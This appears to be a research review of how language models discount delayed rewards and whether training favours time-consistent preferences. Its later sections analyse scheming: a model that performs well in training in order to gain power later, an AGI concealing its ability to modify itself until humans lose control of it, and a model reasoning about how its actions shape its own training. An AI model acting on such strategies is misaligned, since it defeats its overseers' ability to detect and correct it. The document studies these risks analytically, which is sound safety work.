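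Steering a model along a direction learned from project planning changed its advice about money, which is the best evidence so far that different answers about time share an internal cause. This result does not show that the model's position along that direction is stable without steering. A prompt might also shift the model along it, so the answers could share a cause and still vary with the wording.

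### Risk, investment and familiar questions

Attitudes toward risk may be part of the common cause. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), found a direction in models' activations that predicted the models' choices between lotteries. Steering along this direction toward risk seeking also lowered the models' discount rates, and steering toward risk aversion raised them. According to the paper, people show the opposite correlation, and those who are more risk-averse tend to be more patient. The steering had only a weak effect on how generously the models shared money, so it did not change all economic choices alike.

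The models' pattern makes sense if they treat a delayed payment as one that might never arrive. A more cautious agent would then give it less weight, even if it did not care about the delay itself. A researcher could test this explanation by steering the model along the risk direction while the prompt guarantees the payment. If the discount rate still changed, doubt about payment would be a less likely explanation.

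The ability to borrow and save can also hide a person's time preference. Suppose someone can borrow and save at 5% a year and must choose between $100 today and $108 in a year. Even a very impatient person should choose the $108, because they can borrow $102.86 against it and spend that today. A patient person should make the same choice, so the answer depends on the interest rate rather than the person's patience. The rates of about 5% that Fish and colleagues found in several models may likewise reflect knowledge of what money earns. Rewards that cannot be traded, such as relief from an unpleasant task, would be a better test. However, investment returns cannot explain why Qwen3-4B refused $620 in a week.

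The models may also have learned the questions in training. Kirby's items have been public since 1999, and Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B got identical scores on them, though the scale is coarse, so the match could be a coincidence. Qwen3-4B's k rose sharply when the amounts differed from the published ones. This would be expected if the model had learned typical answers to the original questions, but a rule that ignores delay would also raise k. A questionnaire with different amounts but the same indifference values of k would test recall more cleanly.

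Finally, the studies ask models to choose for different people. Qwen3 answered Kirby's items as a fictional adult but advised a user in the steering experiment. Advisers can reasonably recommend waiting without being patient themselves. Even in the investment experiment, where a deadline made one answer correct, most models did better when the prompt described a committee and worse when it described a personal choice.

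### From answers to conduct

No published study appears to compare a language model's discount rate on a questionnaire with its patience in a multi-step task. The nearest is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which gives AI models Kirby's questionnaire as part of research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It draws on a theory in criminology that impatience and rule-breaking are signs of the same lack of self-control. But a model may cheat because it cannot solve the problem honestly, so reward hacking is an uncertain measure of impatience.

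Studies of other traits give reason to doubt that questionnaires predict behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-descriptions with their choices in scenarios built from the same questionnaire statements. The self-descriptions predicted the choices poorly, and often failed even to rank the models correctly. Personality questionnaires designed for people might be unsuitable for models, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from models' own behaviour. The models' reports matched what they did only for verbosity.

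*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) suggests that the method of earlier studies may be partly to blame, because they asked about broad traits and gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions. Kirby's items are also closer to behavior than a self-description is, since the model makes a specific choice, although the payments are hypothetical.

The same doubt applies to people. Measured discount rates are hard to pin down and only weakly predict what people do outside the laboratory, which Tannira and Bettencourt list among the field's open problems. People's scores on Kirby's questionnaire stay fairly stable over a year, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes, so a score can be stable without predicting much.

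A direct test would measure k for several models and then give them a long task in which they could take a small reward early or spend many steps preparing for a larger one. The models would need to be equally able to earn the larger reward. Otherwise, a model might take the early reward because it was unlikely to earn the larger one, and that choice would look like impatience.

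## What language models may inherit from human text

Language models learn by continuing text that people wrote, including surveys, financial advice, economics textbooks and stories about impatient characters. Their answers about delayed payments may therefore partly reflect how people discount. What they inherit depends on which parts of the text they draw on, and the human discount curve itself seems to result largely from mistakes.

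### How people discount

Hyperbolas generally fit the choices of people and animals better than exponential curves do. *Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014) reviews this evidence and adds an experiment with 25 people, nearly all students. Each participant chose between a sum now and a delayed reward, often a series of three payments of $1,000. The first payment was due in three months to seven years, and the others followed at intervals of one or five years. For each schedule, 14 questions narrowed down the immediate sum that the participant valued as much as the delayed reward.

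The model that generally fit best discounts each payment hyperbolically and separately, then adds the results. An average over many exponential discounters, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model, predicts the same additive rule. But the answers were noisy. Some participants valued a reward more when it came later, and others hardly discounted at all.

The usual interpretation is that people have hyperbolic preferences. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested another explanation, that people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. They invented a task that needs the same calculation but involves no waiting. For example, a participant might learn that $50 will shrink by 4% 12 times and that they will receive the remainder immediately. The correct value is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64. Impatience cannot affect the answer, and participants could lose real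 money by getting it wrong.

Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, so their answers followed a hyperbolic pattern. The annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 4.8 percentage points for every 12 additional times a payment shrank. When other participants valued payments with real delays, the rate fell by 5.6 points for each additional year of delay.

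Errors can produce this pattern. A cautious guesser, for example, might move every correct answer one fifth of the way toward $20.

| Times shrunk | 1 | 12 | 84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct value of $50 | $48.00 | $30.64 | $1.62 |
| Value stated | $42.40 | $28.51 | $5.30 |
| Implied loss per step | 15.2% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

The true loss is 4% at every step, but the stated values suggest steep discounting at first and gentle discounting later.

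Five hundred people did both tasks, and those who gave low values in one tended to give low values in the other (a correlation of 0.34). In a separate experiment with delayed payments, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of the questions. Among confident and consistent answers, the discount rate fell only about a tenth as fast as among the rest. The researchers conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the decline. That estimate is less certain than the result of the shrinking task, because confident people may also have different preferences.

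Some of the human pattern does seem to be a preference for immediate money. Moving both payments into the future by the same amount lowered the annual discount rate by about 4 percentage points. The equivalent change in the shrinking task had the opposite effect, so calculation errors do not explain the drop.

### Four routes from text to answers

When a language model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, it could imitate people's choices, repeat economic theory, calculate with interest rates or rely on learned associations between words. These processes should produce different discount curves.

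A model that imitates people's choices, whether those choices reflect preferences or mistakes, should discount steeply at first and more slowly later, as people do. Its discount rate should also be roughly human and change with the person it portrays. The evidence is mixed. In a study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, a heroin-user persona raised the discount rate k on Kirby's questionnaire by almost as large a factor as heroin use does in people, but k stayed far below the human level.

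A model that repeats what it read in economics textbooks has no single discount curve, because textbooks describe both exponential and hyperbolic discounting. Its answer should depend on which passage the question resembles. This could explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro gave contradictory answers to Bini and colleagues and to Fish and colleagues.

A model that calculates with interest rates should discount exponentially, at about the rate that money earns, regardless of who asks. Ross and colleagues note that the rational discount rate for money depends on conditions such as interest rates. GPT-5's nearly constant rate of about 5% looks like the result of an interest-rate calculation.

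A model that mistakenly used simple instead of compound interest would appear to discount hyperbolically, even if it had not copied human impatience. With simple interest at rate r, $1 grows to 1 + rt after t years, so a payment of $1 at that date is worth 1/(1 + rt) today. This is the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + kt) with k = r. At 5%, a payment of $1,000 in 50 years is worth $87 today with compound interest and $286 with simple interest.

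Associations between words need not produce a smooth discount curve. If "now" and "future" affect an answer differently, the answer may change when a prompt says "365 days" instead of "one year". It may also change with the language of the prompt, as Goli and Singh found, or with the size of the sums, as the preprint on framing manipulations suggests. In their steering experiment, Mráz and Shenk tried to limit such effects by multiplying both payments by the same factor, which kept their ratio constant, and by writing delays in days where possible. The steering still changed the model's financial advice, so what a model learns from words about time can affect its choices about money.

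Enke and colleagues' shrinking task could help distinguish these routes. A model that calculates correctly should value the $50 at $30.64 and discount delayed payments at a constant rate. If a model gets the shrinking task right but discounts delayed payments hyperbolically, imitation or recitation is more likely. If both curves are hyperbolic, the model is probably making errors of its own, since few texts are likely to show how people answer the shrinking task.

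### Whose choices does a model imitate?

A model that imitates people must somehow combine many different people, and the combination can have a different discount curve from any of them. Suppose half of the people in the training text discount exponentially with a yearly factor of 0.95 and the other half with 0.60. On average, they value $1 after t years at

(0.95^t + 0.60^t)/2.

The average is 0.775 after one year and (0.599 + 0.006)/2, or 0.302, after ten. The tenth root of 0.302 is 0.887, so the average falls by 22.5% in the first year but by only 11.3% a year over ten years. As in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model, the patient half dominates at long delays. The curve is not a hyperbola, because its yearly factor can never rise above 0.95, but researchers using short delays could easily mistake it for one.

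The median valuation, by contrast, can be exponential. Suppose there are 1,000 people of each type and one more person with a yearly factor of 0.80. The patient people value every delayed payment more than this person does, and the impatient people value it less. This person is therefore in the middle at every delay, so the median valuation is 0.80^t.

A researcher's method can determine which of these curves appears. Suppose a model answers each question as a randomly chosen member of this population would. The researcher could ask either what a later payment is worth today or how large a later payment the model would need to give up $1 today, then average the answers. The researcher could also vary the amounts until the model picks each option half the time, which finds the median person's point of indifference. The table gives the yearly discount factor that each method implies.

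| Delay in years | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average value today | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.928 |
| Half-and-half choices | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Average amount needed later | 0.735 | 0.717 | 0.676 | 0.642 | 0.614 |

The same population seems to become more patient as the delay grows, become less patient, or stay equally patient. In the last row, the impatient people dominate because they would need about $165 in ten years to give up $1 today. A model that always gives the most common answer to a choice between two payments also makes the same choices as the median person.

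If a model plays one consistent character throughout a conversation, the mixture disappears after a few answers. Someone who turns down $1,000 today for $1,300 in a year cannot have an annual discount factor of 0.60, because the later payment would then be worth only $780 to them. To stay in character, the model would have to discount patiently from then on. If the discount rate declines when each question starts a new conversation, but not when the questions are asked in sequence within one conversation, that would suggest a mixture of people.

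It is hard to make a model imitate a particular person by describing them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models participants' age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. These details hardly improved predictions of individuals' responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A model prompted with a persona may therefore still imitate roughly the same mixture of people as it would without one.

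### A network trained only on sums

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, took human prose out of the training data altogether. They trained a small language model called Arithmetic-GPT, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as

0.8*1 + 0.8^2*10 = 7.2.

An exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 would value a payment of 1 after one step at 0.8 and a payment of 10 after two steps at 6.4, for a total of 7.2.

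The researchers made four versions of the data. In the uniform version, all discount factors between 0 and 1 were equally likely, as were all amounts between 0 and 300. In the "ecological" version, the factors were distributed like the probabilities that English phrases express, which are mostly near 0 or 1, and the amounts were distributed like debits from British bank accounts, which are mostly small. The other two versions had the same numbers but no answers and random signs, so the network could not learn to do the sums.

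They then froze the network and showed it choices, written as sums, from two experiments on people, one with 221 participants and the other with 12,906. A regression used the network's activations to predict how often people chose each option. The table shows the share of the variation in human choices that each method explained, both in the data used to fit it and in held-out choices.

| Source of the prediction | Smaller experiment: fitted | Smaller experiment: held back | Larger experiment: fitted | Larger experiment: held back |
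| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sums | 64.0% | 56.7% | 96.1% | 81.5% |
| Uniform, answers removed | 59.8% | 51.1% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Ecological sums | 67.8% | 57.1% | 95.5% | 83.7% |
| Ecological, answers removed | 60.7% | 55.3% | 80.1% | 68.3% |
| Untrained network | 10.8% | 15.3% | 21.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, activations | 66.5% | 52.7% | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, own choices | 4.0% | – | 3.0% | – |
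| Hyperbola | 53.4% | – | 36.1% | – |

In the larger experiment, learning to do the sums clearly helped, but realistic frequencies added at most about two percentage points on the held-back choices. On risky choices, a model trained on ecological sums explained 57.7% of the held-back variation, compared with 56.4% for one trained on uniform sums. Training on ten thousand equations worked as well as training on a million.

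Arithmetic-GPT predicted human choices better than the standard hyperbolic model, but the comparison is uneven. The hyperbolic model has one discount parameter, whereas the regression that predicted choices from Arithmetic-GPT's activations had 960 inputs. Even with activations from an untrained network with random weights, the regression explained half of the variation in the held-out data from the larger experiment. The regression was also fitted to human choices, which the network had not been trained on. Zhu and colleagues therefore showed that training on arithmetic gives a network numerical features from which human choices are easy to predict, but they never had the network itself choose between payments.

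A model may contain the information needed to predict people's choices without choosing as they do. For example, Llama 3's activations explained 98% of the variation in the larger experiment, while its own choices explained 3%.

The researchers also converted the discount factor incorrectly. They fixed it at 0.85 per year and give 0.99 as the daily equivalent, but 0.99 per day amounts to 0.026 per year. The correct daily factor is about 0.9996. If they used the rounded factor for delays stated in days, they discounted those delays far more steeply than delays stated in years. Part of the human-like pattern could then have been in the input already.

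### The discount curve inside the network

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a discount curve in the network trained on ecological sums. They fed it the whole-number powers of 0.99 from 0.99^0 to 0.99^30, placed the resulting activations on a line so that similar ones were close together, and rescaled the line to run from 0 to 1. Distant times were closer together on the line than near times. The best-fitting hyperbola had a k of 0.08, within the 0.01 to 0.1 range they consider typical of people.

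That match means little, because the rescaling largely determines k. The true factors fall only from 1 to 0.74 over the 30 steps, and rescaling stretches this into a fall from 1 to 0. If the network had represented the exponential factors perfectly, the same procedure would have given a k of just under 0.1.

The bend in the curve is more informative. The network trained on ecological arithmetic problems had human-like bends in its representations of probabilities, amounts and discount factors, while the other versions and Llama 3 had fewer. A likely reason is that numbers near 1 were common in the ecological data, so the network learned to distinguish 0.99 from 0.95 more sharply than 0.79 from 0.75. Such a network would probably give the first few steps of delay more weight than later ones, even though its training data contained only numbers, with no dates.

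A large language model can therefore give hyperbolic answers without having copied people's choices, since learning how often different numbers occur can be enough to distort how it represents delays. However, the numbers themselves came from human language and spending, so some human influence remained. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that calculation errors could explain why people depart from exponential discounting, which is close to Enke and colleagues' conclusion. Arithmetic-GPT is an odd model of such errors because it answered about 98% of ecological sums correctly.

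### What later training changes

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, give answers that people approve of, or reason its way to correct solutions. If a model's time preferences come from imitating people, post-training could weaken them or replace them with calculation.

Binz and colleagues collected about 26 million responses from psychology experiments and used a held-out subset to compare base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They measured the probability each model assigned to the person's actual response. Post-training made the predictions slightly worse, by 0.11 standard deviations on average for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

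The collection includes experiments on delayed rewards, and the predictions became worse in every domain. But this doesn't show how discounting changed, because a model could lose accuracy by becoming more patient than people, less patient, or more exponential in its discounting.

Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, which seems to conflict with this trend. But they used classic textbook questions, so the more advanced models could simply have been better at reciting familiar answers, even if they were becoming less human-like on other questions.

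*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained model usually predicted better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in simple lotteries, by about two to one. The researchers conclude that post-training pushes models toward the choices that theory prescribes, which improves their predictions when people roughly follow the theory. Binz and colleagues found no such exception to the base models' advantage, perhaps because they scored individual responses, while Shapira and colleagues compared predictions for lotteries with the share of people who chose each option.

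In one of the games with several rounds, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, so rejecting an offer means waiting for a smaller total. Base models predicted people's decisions better in 75 of 79 comparisons. But the experimenters set the rate at which the money lost value, and people may reject an offer because they think it is unfair or want a better one. The result therefore doesn't show how either kind of model discounts.

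In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted standard economic models of risk to language models' choices between lotteries and found that instruction tuning made those choices more predictable. The best economic model correctly predicted 70% of choices by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 94% by the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figure rose from 75% to 83%. The base and tuned versions had fairly similar scores on a risk questionnaire, but prompts that asked for boldness or caution changed the tuned versions' scores more. Wang, Li and Chen, like Buchanan and Foster, also showed that developers can train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk.

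None of these studies reports a discount rate for the same model before and after post-training. Results on lotteries may be a poor guide to how post-training changes discounting, because a model can handle risk well but time badly. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent and moved them toward maximizing expected value, yet Qwen3-4B still required less compensation for longer delays. They suggest training models explicitly on time and on what money could earn elsewhere.

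A base model and its post-trained version could be compared directly by giving both the same choices between earlier and later payments, written as a survey transcript that the base model could continue. If post-training replaces imitation with calculation, the post-trained model's discount rate should be more constant across delays and closer to market interest rates. Asking each question both as a personal choice and as a request for advice from a user would show whether the model's preference had changed or only the role it was playing.

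## Whether optimization pressure favours time-consistent preferences

Training that rewards good results could change how patient a model is. It could also remove preference reversals, since an agent that keeps abandoning its plans wastes effort and loses reward. Evolution and an agent's changes to its own software could have the same effect. All three processes exert optimization pressure, meaning that they keep or strengthen whatever scores well.

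Optimization pressure that favours time-consistent preferences need not favour exponential discounting or patience. An agent that discounts hyperbolically from a fixed start time is consistent but not exponential, and an exponential agent with γ = 0.5 is consistent but extremely impatient.

### Exploitation by trade

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically by delay with k = 1 per day and holds a claim to 10 on day 10. A trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 15 on day 11. On day 0, the agent values its current claim at 10/11 (about 0.91) and the new one at 15/12 (1.25), so a naive agent will pay a fee of 0.3 for the exchange. On day 10, the agent values the 15 at only 7.5 because it is still a day away, so the agent pays 2 to switch back. It ends up with the 10 it had at the start, minus 2.3 in fees.

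Economists call such a series of trades a money pump. An exponential agent never pays both fees, because it prefers the 15 on both days if γ is above 2/3 and the 10 on both days if γ is below that. A start-based hyperbolic agent is also safe, since on day 10 it still weights the two dates by 1/11 and 1/12. The threat of exploitation is therefore an argument only for consistency. An agent with γ = 0.5 would give up 5 to avoid waiting one day, but the trader could not sell it both exchanges.

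*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) notes that many people treat vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of limited rationality. It also recalls a theorem that shoppers' purchases contain no money pump exactly when they maximize the value of the goods minus their cost, for some well-behaved measure of value. Economists' usual test of rationality is less strict. It requires only that choices maximize some utility function, so an agent can pass it and still be exploitable.

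An agent can also escape the pump without changing its preferences if it is sophisticated, which *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes as anticipating how those preferences will change. On day 0, it predicts that it will pay 2 to switch back on day 10. The first exchange is therefore worth −0.3 + 8/11, or 0.43, which is less than the 0.91 its original claim is worth, so it refuses. It still misses out on the 15 it preferred on day 0, and it would pay up to 0.34 for an exchange that it could not reverse.

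An agent may therefore learn foresight from its losses without changing how it discounts. Pigeons seem to have done this when they learned to peck a key that disabled their own option to switch.

Training can also penalize these losses only if they occur during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait in a model's outputs changes according to the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

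ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is an output's score for the trait, T is the average score, and ω is the factor by which a training update changes the output's probability. Let s be 1 if the agent pays both fees and 0 otherwise. If 20% of outputs score 1 and an update multiplies their probability by 0.9, the covariance is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02, so their share falls to 18%. If the agent never meets the trader, every s is 0 and so is the covariance.

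Under the same equation, a trait can spread without being rewarded. Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with the quality of the answers, and less common when the correlation was negative. They also trained a small language model to solve arithmetic problems, rewarding only correct answers, and measured its tendency to be swayed by a user's wrong hints. The equation closely matched the changes in this tendency.

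Training that rewards solving hard problems could reinforce a habit of keeping to plans, if successful outputs tend to follow a plan through to the end. Training on one task can change how a network behaves on others, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. A model's time preferences could therefore drift in either direction during training that contains no choices about time.

### Agents that change their own preferences

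Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks, might remove its own time inconsistency. An agent generally has reason to preserve its goals, because it will achieve less of what it now wants if it later wants something else. If its preferences are time-inconsistent, its future selves are in some sense other agents, and it has reason to make their preferences match its current ones.

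Suppose it begins with the weights 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay from the present. It can replace them with

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the time since the change. If the agent in the trading example does this on day 0, then on day 10 it weights that day by 1/11 and the next by 1/12, just as it did at the start. It therefore waits for the 15.

An agent that modifies itself to lock in its current ranking of dated outcomes becomes a start-based discounter, measuring delay from the moment of the change. It doesn't become an exponential discounter. If the change happens on day 0 and the agent is offered 10 that day or 15 the next, it takes the 10, both before and after the change. If the modified agent gets the same offer on day 10, it waits. An exponential agent would choose the same way on both days. However impatient it was, it would have no inconsistency to repair, so this kind of self-modification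 wouldn't make it more patient.

The result also depends on when the agent rewrites its preferences. With its original weights, the agent is indifferent between the two claims on day 9 and prefers the 10 after that. If it rewrites its preferences on day 10, it makes the preference for the 10 permanent. A naive agent has no reason to rewrite its preferences, because it doesn't foresee that they will reverse.

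Miller and Yampolskiy warn AGI theorists against assuming that a rational AGI would have time-consistent preferences. In economics, rationality requires an agent's preferences to be complete and free of cycles, but they need not agree with its later preferences. Paul Samuelson, who proposed exponential discounting in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

They also argue that if an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, its preferences will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This is less convincing, since training does not pick discount functions at random. An agent that weights all dates equally is time-consistent, and so is one that cares only about finishing a job by a fixed date. Training might favour these simple cases.

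Their reasons why an AGI might leave an inconsistency in place are stronger. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its goals. It may dislike the change, or be unable to make it without giving up other goals. It may prefer to bind its future self in another way, such as reducing that self's intelligence or information so that it defers to the earlier plan. It may hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer control it, or postpone the change because acting quickly is worth more. Finally, relativity means that less time passes for a copy of the AGI travelling near the speed of light, so that copy and the original may disagree about how much to discount.

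The first of these obstacles is the most relevant to language models, which do not normally edit their own parameters but may still be able to influence their training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that a language model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The tests did not mention training or future models. A model that foresaw its own reversals could in principle reason similarly and choose patiently in training to become an agent that keeps its plans.

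### When the score covers the whole episode

Designers often score an agent on a whole episode, using weights that stay fixed throughout. The table shows how three plans score under three rules when both trades take place within one episode.

| Scoring rule | Keep the 10 | Switch to the 15 and wait | Switch, then switch back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undiscounted | 10 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| Hyperbolic from the start, k = 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
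| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

Under any rule that gives each date a fixed, positive weight, switching back and forth scores lower than keeping the 10, because it yields the same 10 minus two fees. The rules differ only in how they rank the other two plans. Scoring whole episodes therefore penalizes this reversal whatever the shape of the discount curve, but it encourages patience only if the scoring rule puts enough weight on later rewards.

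An agent that abandons its plans can do worse even when no trader exploits it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* points out that a naive walker who sets out for the vegetarian café but ends up in the doughnut shop takes a suboptimal route whichever place she prefers. A policy-gradient method that scores the whole walk would make such routes less likely. In Moghimi and colleagues' Atari experiments, the start-based agent usually outscored the delay-based one, which fits this argument, but the start-based agent also became more patient as each game went on.

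Optimization pressure applies only to the trade-offs that occur in training. A coding agent may learn to write tests first because they save work an hour later, without ever having to choose between sums of money due on different dates. Any consistency it learns might carry over to such choices. Mráz and Shenk found that a direction learned from project planning also changed a model's financial advice, so a model may use some of the same mechanisms for both. But their result concerned how patient the advice was, not whether the model would keep to a plan.

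The pressure is also weak when preference reversals reduce reward only slightly. Lattimore and Hutter's result on nearly consistent agents implies that removing the last traces of inconsistency during training adds little reward.

Scoring can reward reversals if it depends on people's judgements instead of final results. Suppose a person rates each decision as the agent makes it and discounts by delay with k = 1. The rater approves of a plan to wait for the 15 on day 0, but approves of taking the 10 on day 10. An agent trained on these ratings would learn to make the plan and then abandon it.

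### Goals that outlast the episode

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the period that designers call an episode from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update can depend on what happens after training ends.

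Designers can't rely on where they drew the episode boundary to tell how far ahead training makes an agent look. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which each day counts as an episode, and an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient methods learn to take the 1. Q-learning is supposed to ignore rewards in later episodes, but with some settings it learned to give the 10 almost 90% of the time.

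The agent that takes the 1 maximizes each day's reward, but its preferences change from one day to the next. On day 1 it gives no weight to day 2's reward, and on day 2 it gives that reward full weight, which violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. From day 2 onward it receives 1 a day, whereas an agent that always gave would receive 10 a day. Optimization pressure that stops at the end of each episode can therefore make an agent's preferences consistent within episodes while leaving them inconsistent between episodes.

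Training may also produce goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to value coins over all time and score just as well, provided it never sacrifices coins in the first ten minutes for more coins later. How it discounts coins after the tenth minute doesn't affect its reward, so training puts no direct pressure on that part of its discount curve. That part could be flat, exponential or hyperbolic, and it could lead to preference reversals.

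Longer episodes move this boundary but don't remove it. If updates depend on what happens up to a month after an action, training can penalize plans that fail within the month, but not a lack of concern for the next century. Carlsmith still expects long episodes to make goals that outlast them somewhat more likely, because a model trained this way will have had more practice thinking about long-term consequences and might develop goals about them. Carlsmith describes part of this reasoning as a hazy intuition that is hard to justify.

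Developers may also want a model to pursue results too distant to wait for, such as a company's profit over the next year. They can reward it for actions they expect to lead to those results. This could produce a model that cares about the results, or one that cares only about impressing its evaluators. Carlsmith adds that such evaluations are noisier than real outcomes, which makes it harder to tell which long-term goal training is instilling. The noise would also hide the discount function. A model that values profit for three years and one that values it forever might recommend the same action today and receive the same rating.

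### Waiting or acting early

Time preferences matter most for safety if a model has goals that conflict with those of its developers. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a plan requires the model to pass up smaller gains along the way.

Suppose a model could either take a forbidden gain of 10 on day 30, which would expose it, or behave well until day 60 and then gain 25. The table shows the value of waiting divided by the value of acting on day 30. The model prefers to wait when this ratio is above 1.

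| Discounting | Ratio on day 0 | Ratio on day 30 | What the model does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, γ = 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.36 | Waits |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Acts on day 30, as planned |
| Hyperbolic from the start, k = 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.43 | Waits |
| Hyperbolic by delay, naive, k = 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.63 | Plans to wait but acts on day 30 |

A model needs patience to find waiting worthwhile and consistent preferences to follow through. A test that offered a tempting gain on day 30 would expose the impatient model and the inconsistent one, but not the two that wait. A sophisticated model with inconsistent preferences would foresee that it would give in. It might look for a way to bind itself, or it might see no point in a long pretence that it could not sustain.

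Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences, because a system that disagrees with its future self is harder to predict and align. This is good advice if the programmers also get the goals right. If they don't, consistency can make the model more dangerous, because a patient model will stick to its plan to wait. An inconsistent model is more likely to reveal itself early, though it could do serious damage when it does.

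Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's goals would reliably survive further training, or that the schemer would later gain enough power to justify waiting. Suppose a model has no time preference but expects a 4% chance each day that retraining will change its goals. A gain of 25 on day 30 is then worth only 25 × 0.96^30, or about 7.3, to the model today, so it acts early and looks impatient even though its choices are consistent over time.

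A model that starts each conversation with no memory cannot stick to an earlier plan, so to keep waiting it must reach that decision again each time. If it also doesn't know the date or how long ago it began, it can discount only by delay. By Strotz's theorem, only exponential weights (including equal weights for all dates) then guarantee the same ranking every time. A model that knows the date can also stay consistent with non-exponential weights if they depend on the calendar date instead of the delay.

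### Evidence from animals and larger models

Evolution has applied optimization pressure for far longer than any training run, yet it produced animals that reverse their preferences, such as the pigeons that switched to a smaller, earlier meal. People also reverse their preferences, and Skalse and Abate call this an important reason to model human choices with hyperbolic discounting.

The pigeon's switching shows that optimization pressure does not always produce consistency. It is weaker evidence about settings where reversals are frequent and harmful. A wild pigeon probably seldom chooses between two meals with fixed, known delays. If food in the wild often arrives early, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, switching may serve the pigeon well.

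Evolution is also a poor guide to how patient an optimized agent will be. Carlsmith points out that longtermists try to influence what happens in a trillion years, although evolution has run for only a few billion and cannot have selected for such effects. Yet evolution also produced animals that grab a small meal when it is near.

In the GPT-4o experiment, hyperbolas fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and exponential curves fitted them worse. This is also evidence against the idea that greater capability brings exponential discounting. But a larger model has not necessarily had more training on the consequences of its choices. It may just be better at reproducing what people write about money and time.

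The fits also show the shape of a discount curve but not whether the models keep to their plans. An agent that discounts hyperbolically from a fixed start date would give the same answers on its first day and never reverse its preferences. The trend is therefore evidence against pressure toward exponential discounting, but not against pressure toward time-consistent preferences. Even the evidence against exponential discounting is mixed, since Fish and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a nearly constant discount rate.

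### What varied training might select

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One such pressure may come from training models on many kinds of task at once, as developers now do. For a fixed amount of computing, training on more kinds of task could favour strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

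As a simplified example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 training updates. If the developer uses them all in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced as often as a general habit. If the developer divides them evenly among 100 environments, each local trick gets at most 100 updates, while a habit that helps in every environment and carries over between them can still be reinforced by all 10,000.

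Varied training could favour keeping to a plan, but only if many of the environments contain a larger reward that takes preparation and a smaller one that tempts the agent away. A hundred tasks that each reward only a final answer would provide variety without that temptation.

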